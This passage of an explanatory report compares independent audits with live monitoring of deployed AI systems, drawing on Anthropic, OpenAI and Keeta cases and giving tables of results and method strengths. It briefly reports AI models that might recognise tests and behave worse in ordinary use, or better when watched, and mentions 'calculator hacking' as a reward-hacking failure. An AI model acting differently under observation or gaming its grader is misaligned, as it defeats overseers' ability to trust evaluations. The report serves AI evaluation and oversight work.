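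An audit in February would have come too early to find any of the three changes. An April audit of the same models through Anthropic's API would also have missed them, because they affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. A wider test could have caught the length limit before release. An auditor would have found the lost reasoning only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it. More testing wouldn't have settled the question of effort, because Anthropic already knew about the small loss and had misjudged how much users would mind it.

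Monitoring can also reveal uses that nobody planned for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Scenarios based on the previous year's use would probably have included too few of these conversations.

Monitoring a system in ordinary use can expose behaviour that it doesn't show in tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a manipulated test. The cars' software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model that recognises tests could similarly pass an audit and then behave worse in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that a model might also behave better when it knows that someone is monitoring its live work.

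### Both methods on one system

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run both an independent audit and continuous monitoring on the same system and listed the failures that only one of them found.

The closest comparison comes from Jiang and colleagues, who both build and evaluate Keeta's customer-service agent. They tested six versions of the agent on the same 559 simulated cases. Each version also served some real customers while GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace, served others.

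| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated conversations with a confirmed failure | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |

Over the whole series, both kinds of evidence point to improvement. But from V0 to V1, the test results improved while the gap in satisfaction grew from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Someone who had seen only the simulation would have expected satisfaction to improve. That change may be noise, because few people left ratings in the early periods. The leads over GPT-5.4 for V4 and V5 could also be due to chance.

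The measures can also disagree when both are accurate. A customer who asks for a refund the rules don't allow may rate an agent that wrongly pays higher than one that correctly refuses. Jiang and colleagues add that ratings reflect late couriers and bad food as well as the agent's decisions. They haven't measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones, and they don't report which individual failures appeared in only one kind of evidence.

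OpenAI's replay forecasts, which badly underestimated calculator hacking, are another partial comparison between audits and monitoring. However, the replay and the live measurements used the same grader, so both would miss anything it couldn't detect.

A study could also estimate how many faults both methods miss. If an audit finds 40 distinct faults, monitoring finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The two lists contain 58 different faults, which leaves 42 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a fault found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. The true total is higher than 100 if some faults are easier to find by either method, and lower if the methods tend to find different kinds of fault.

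### Matching methods to failures

Without such a study, nobody can give reliable detection rates for each method. The entries in this table are judgments based on how the methods work and on the cases above.

| Failure | Monitoring | Replay | Hypothetical scenarios | Challenge exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common error with a quick, clear outcome | Strong | Strong | Finds it, but gives no real rate | Finds it, but gives no real rate |
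| Good applicant refused | Weak, as no outcome arrives | Weak, for the same reason | Can show unfair treatment | Can show unfair treatment |
| Outcome changed by an alert | Misleading | Strong on cases from before the alerts | Useful if experts agree on the answer | Little use |
| Situation that has not arisen | None | Only if the auditor alters old cases | Strong if somebody thinks of it | Strong if testers look for it |
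| Plausible but false output | Weak unless somebody checks the facts | Strong with a reference answer | Strong with a reference answer | Useful |
| Error in a small group | Weak unless staff track the group | Strong with enough old cases | Strong if the group is known | Depends on the testers |
| Deliberate attack | Attacks that have already begun | Known attacks | Attacks the author imagines | Strong |
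| Activity nobody records | None | None | Only if somebody tests for the gap | Can reveal the gap |
| Change after the audit | Strong if the effect is large | Only if rerun | Only if rerun | Only if rerun |
| New kind of use | Strong | Only with recent cases | Only if somebody anticipates it | Occasional |

Each method can supply cases to the others. When Keeta's reviewers confirm a failure in a live conversation, they first check whether the model caused it. Where possible, they rerun the case, changing the model, its instructions or its tools one at a time. If the model was at fault, they cut the conversation just before its first wrong decision and keep only the information available to the model at that point. An outside auditor could replay the same kind of record. Keeta trains the model on its cases, so it keeps them out of the test it uses to decide whether a new version is ready.

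Live failures can also show which scenarios an audit lacks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures.

An audit can show staff what to monitor. If the model often misses sepsis in hypothetical cases of mothers who take beta-blockers, the hospital can have a nurse check every real mother who takes them, even though only about two arrive each year.

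An auditor can also test the monitor itself by planting dangerous replies in a copy of last month's chatbot log and counting how many the monitor flags. This works only if the planted replies are about as hard to spot as real ones, and it doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.
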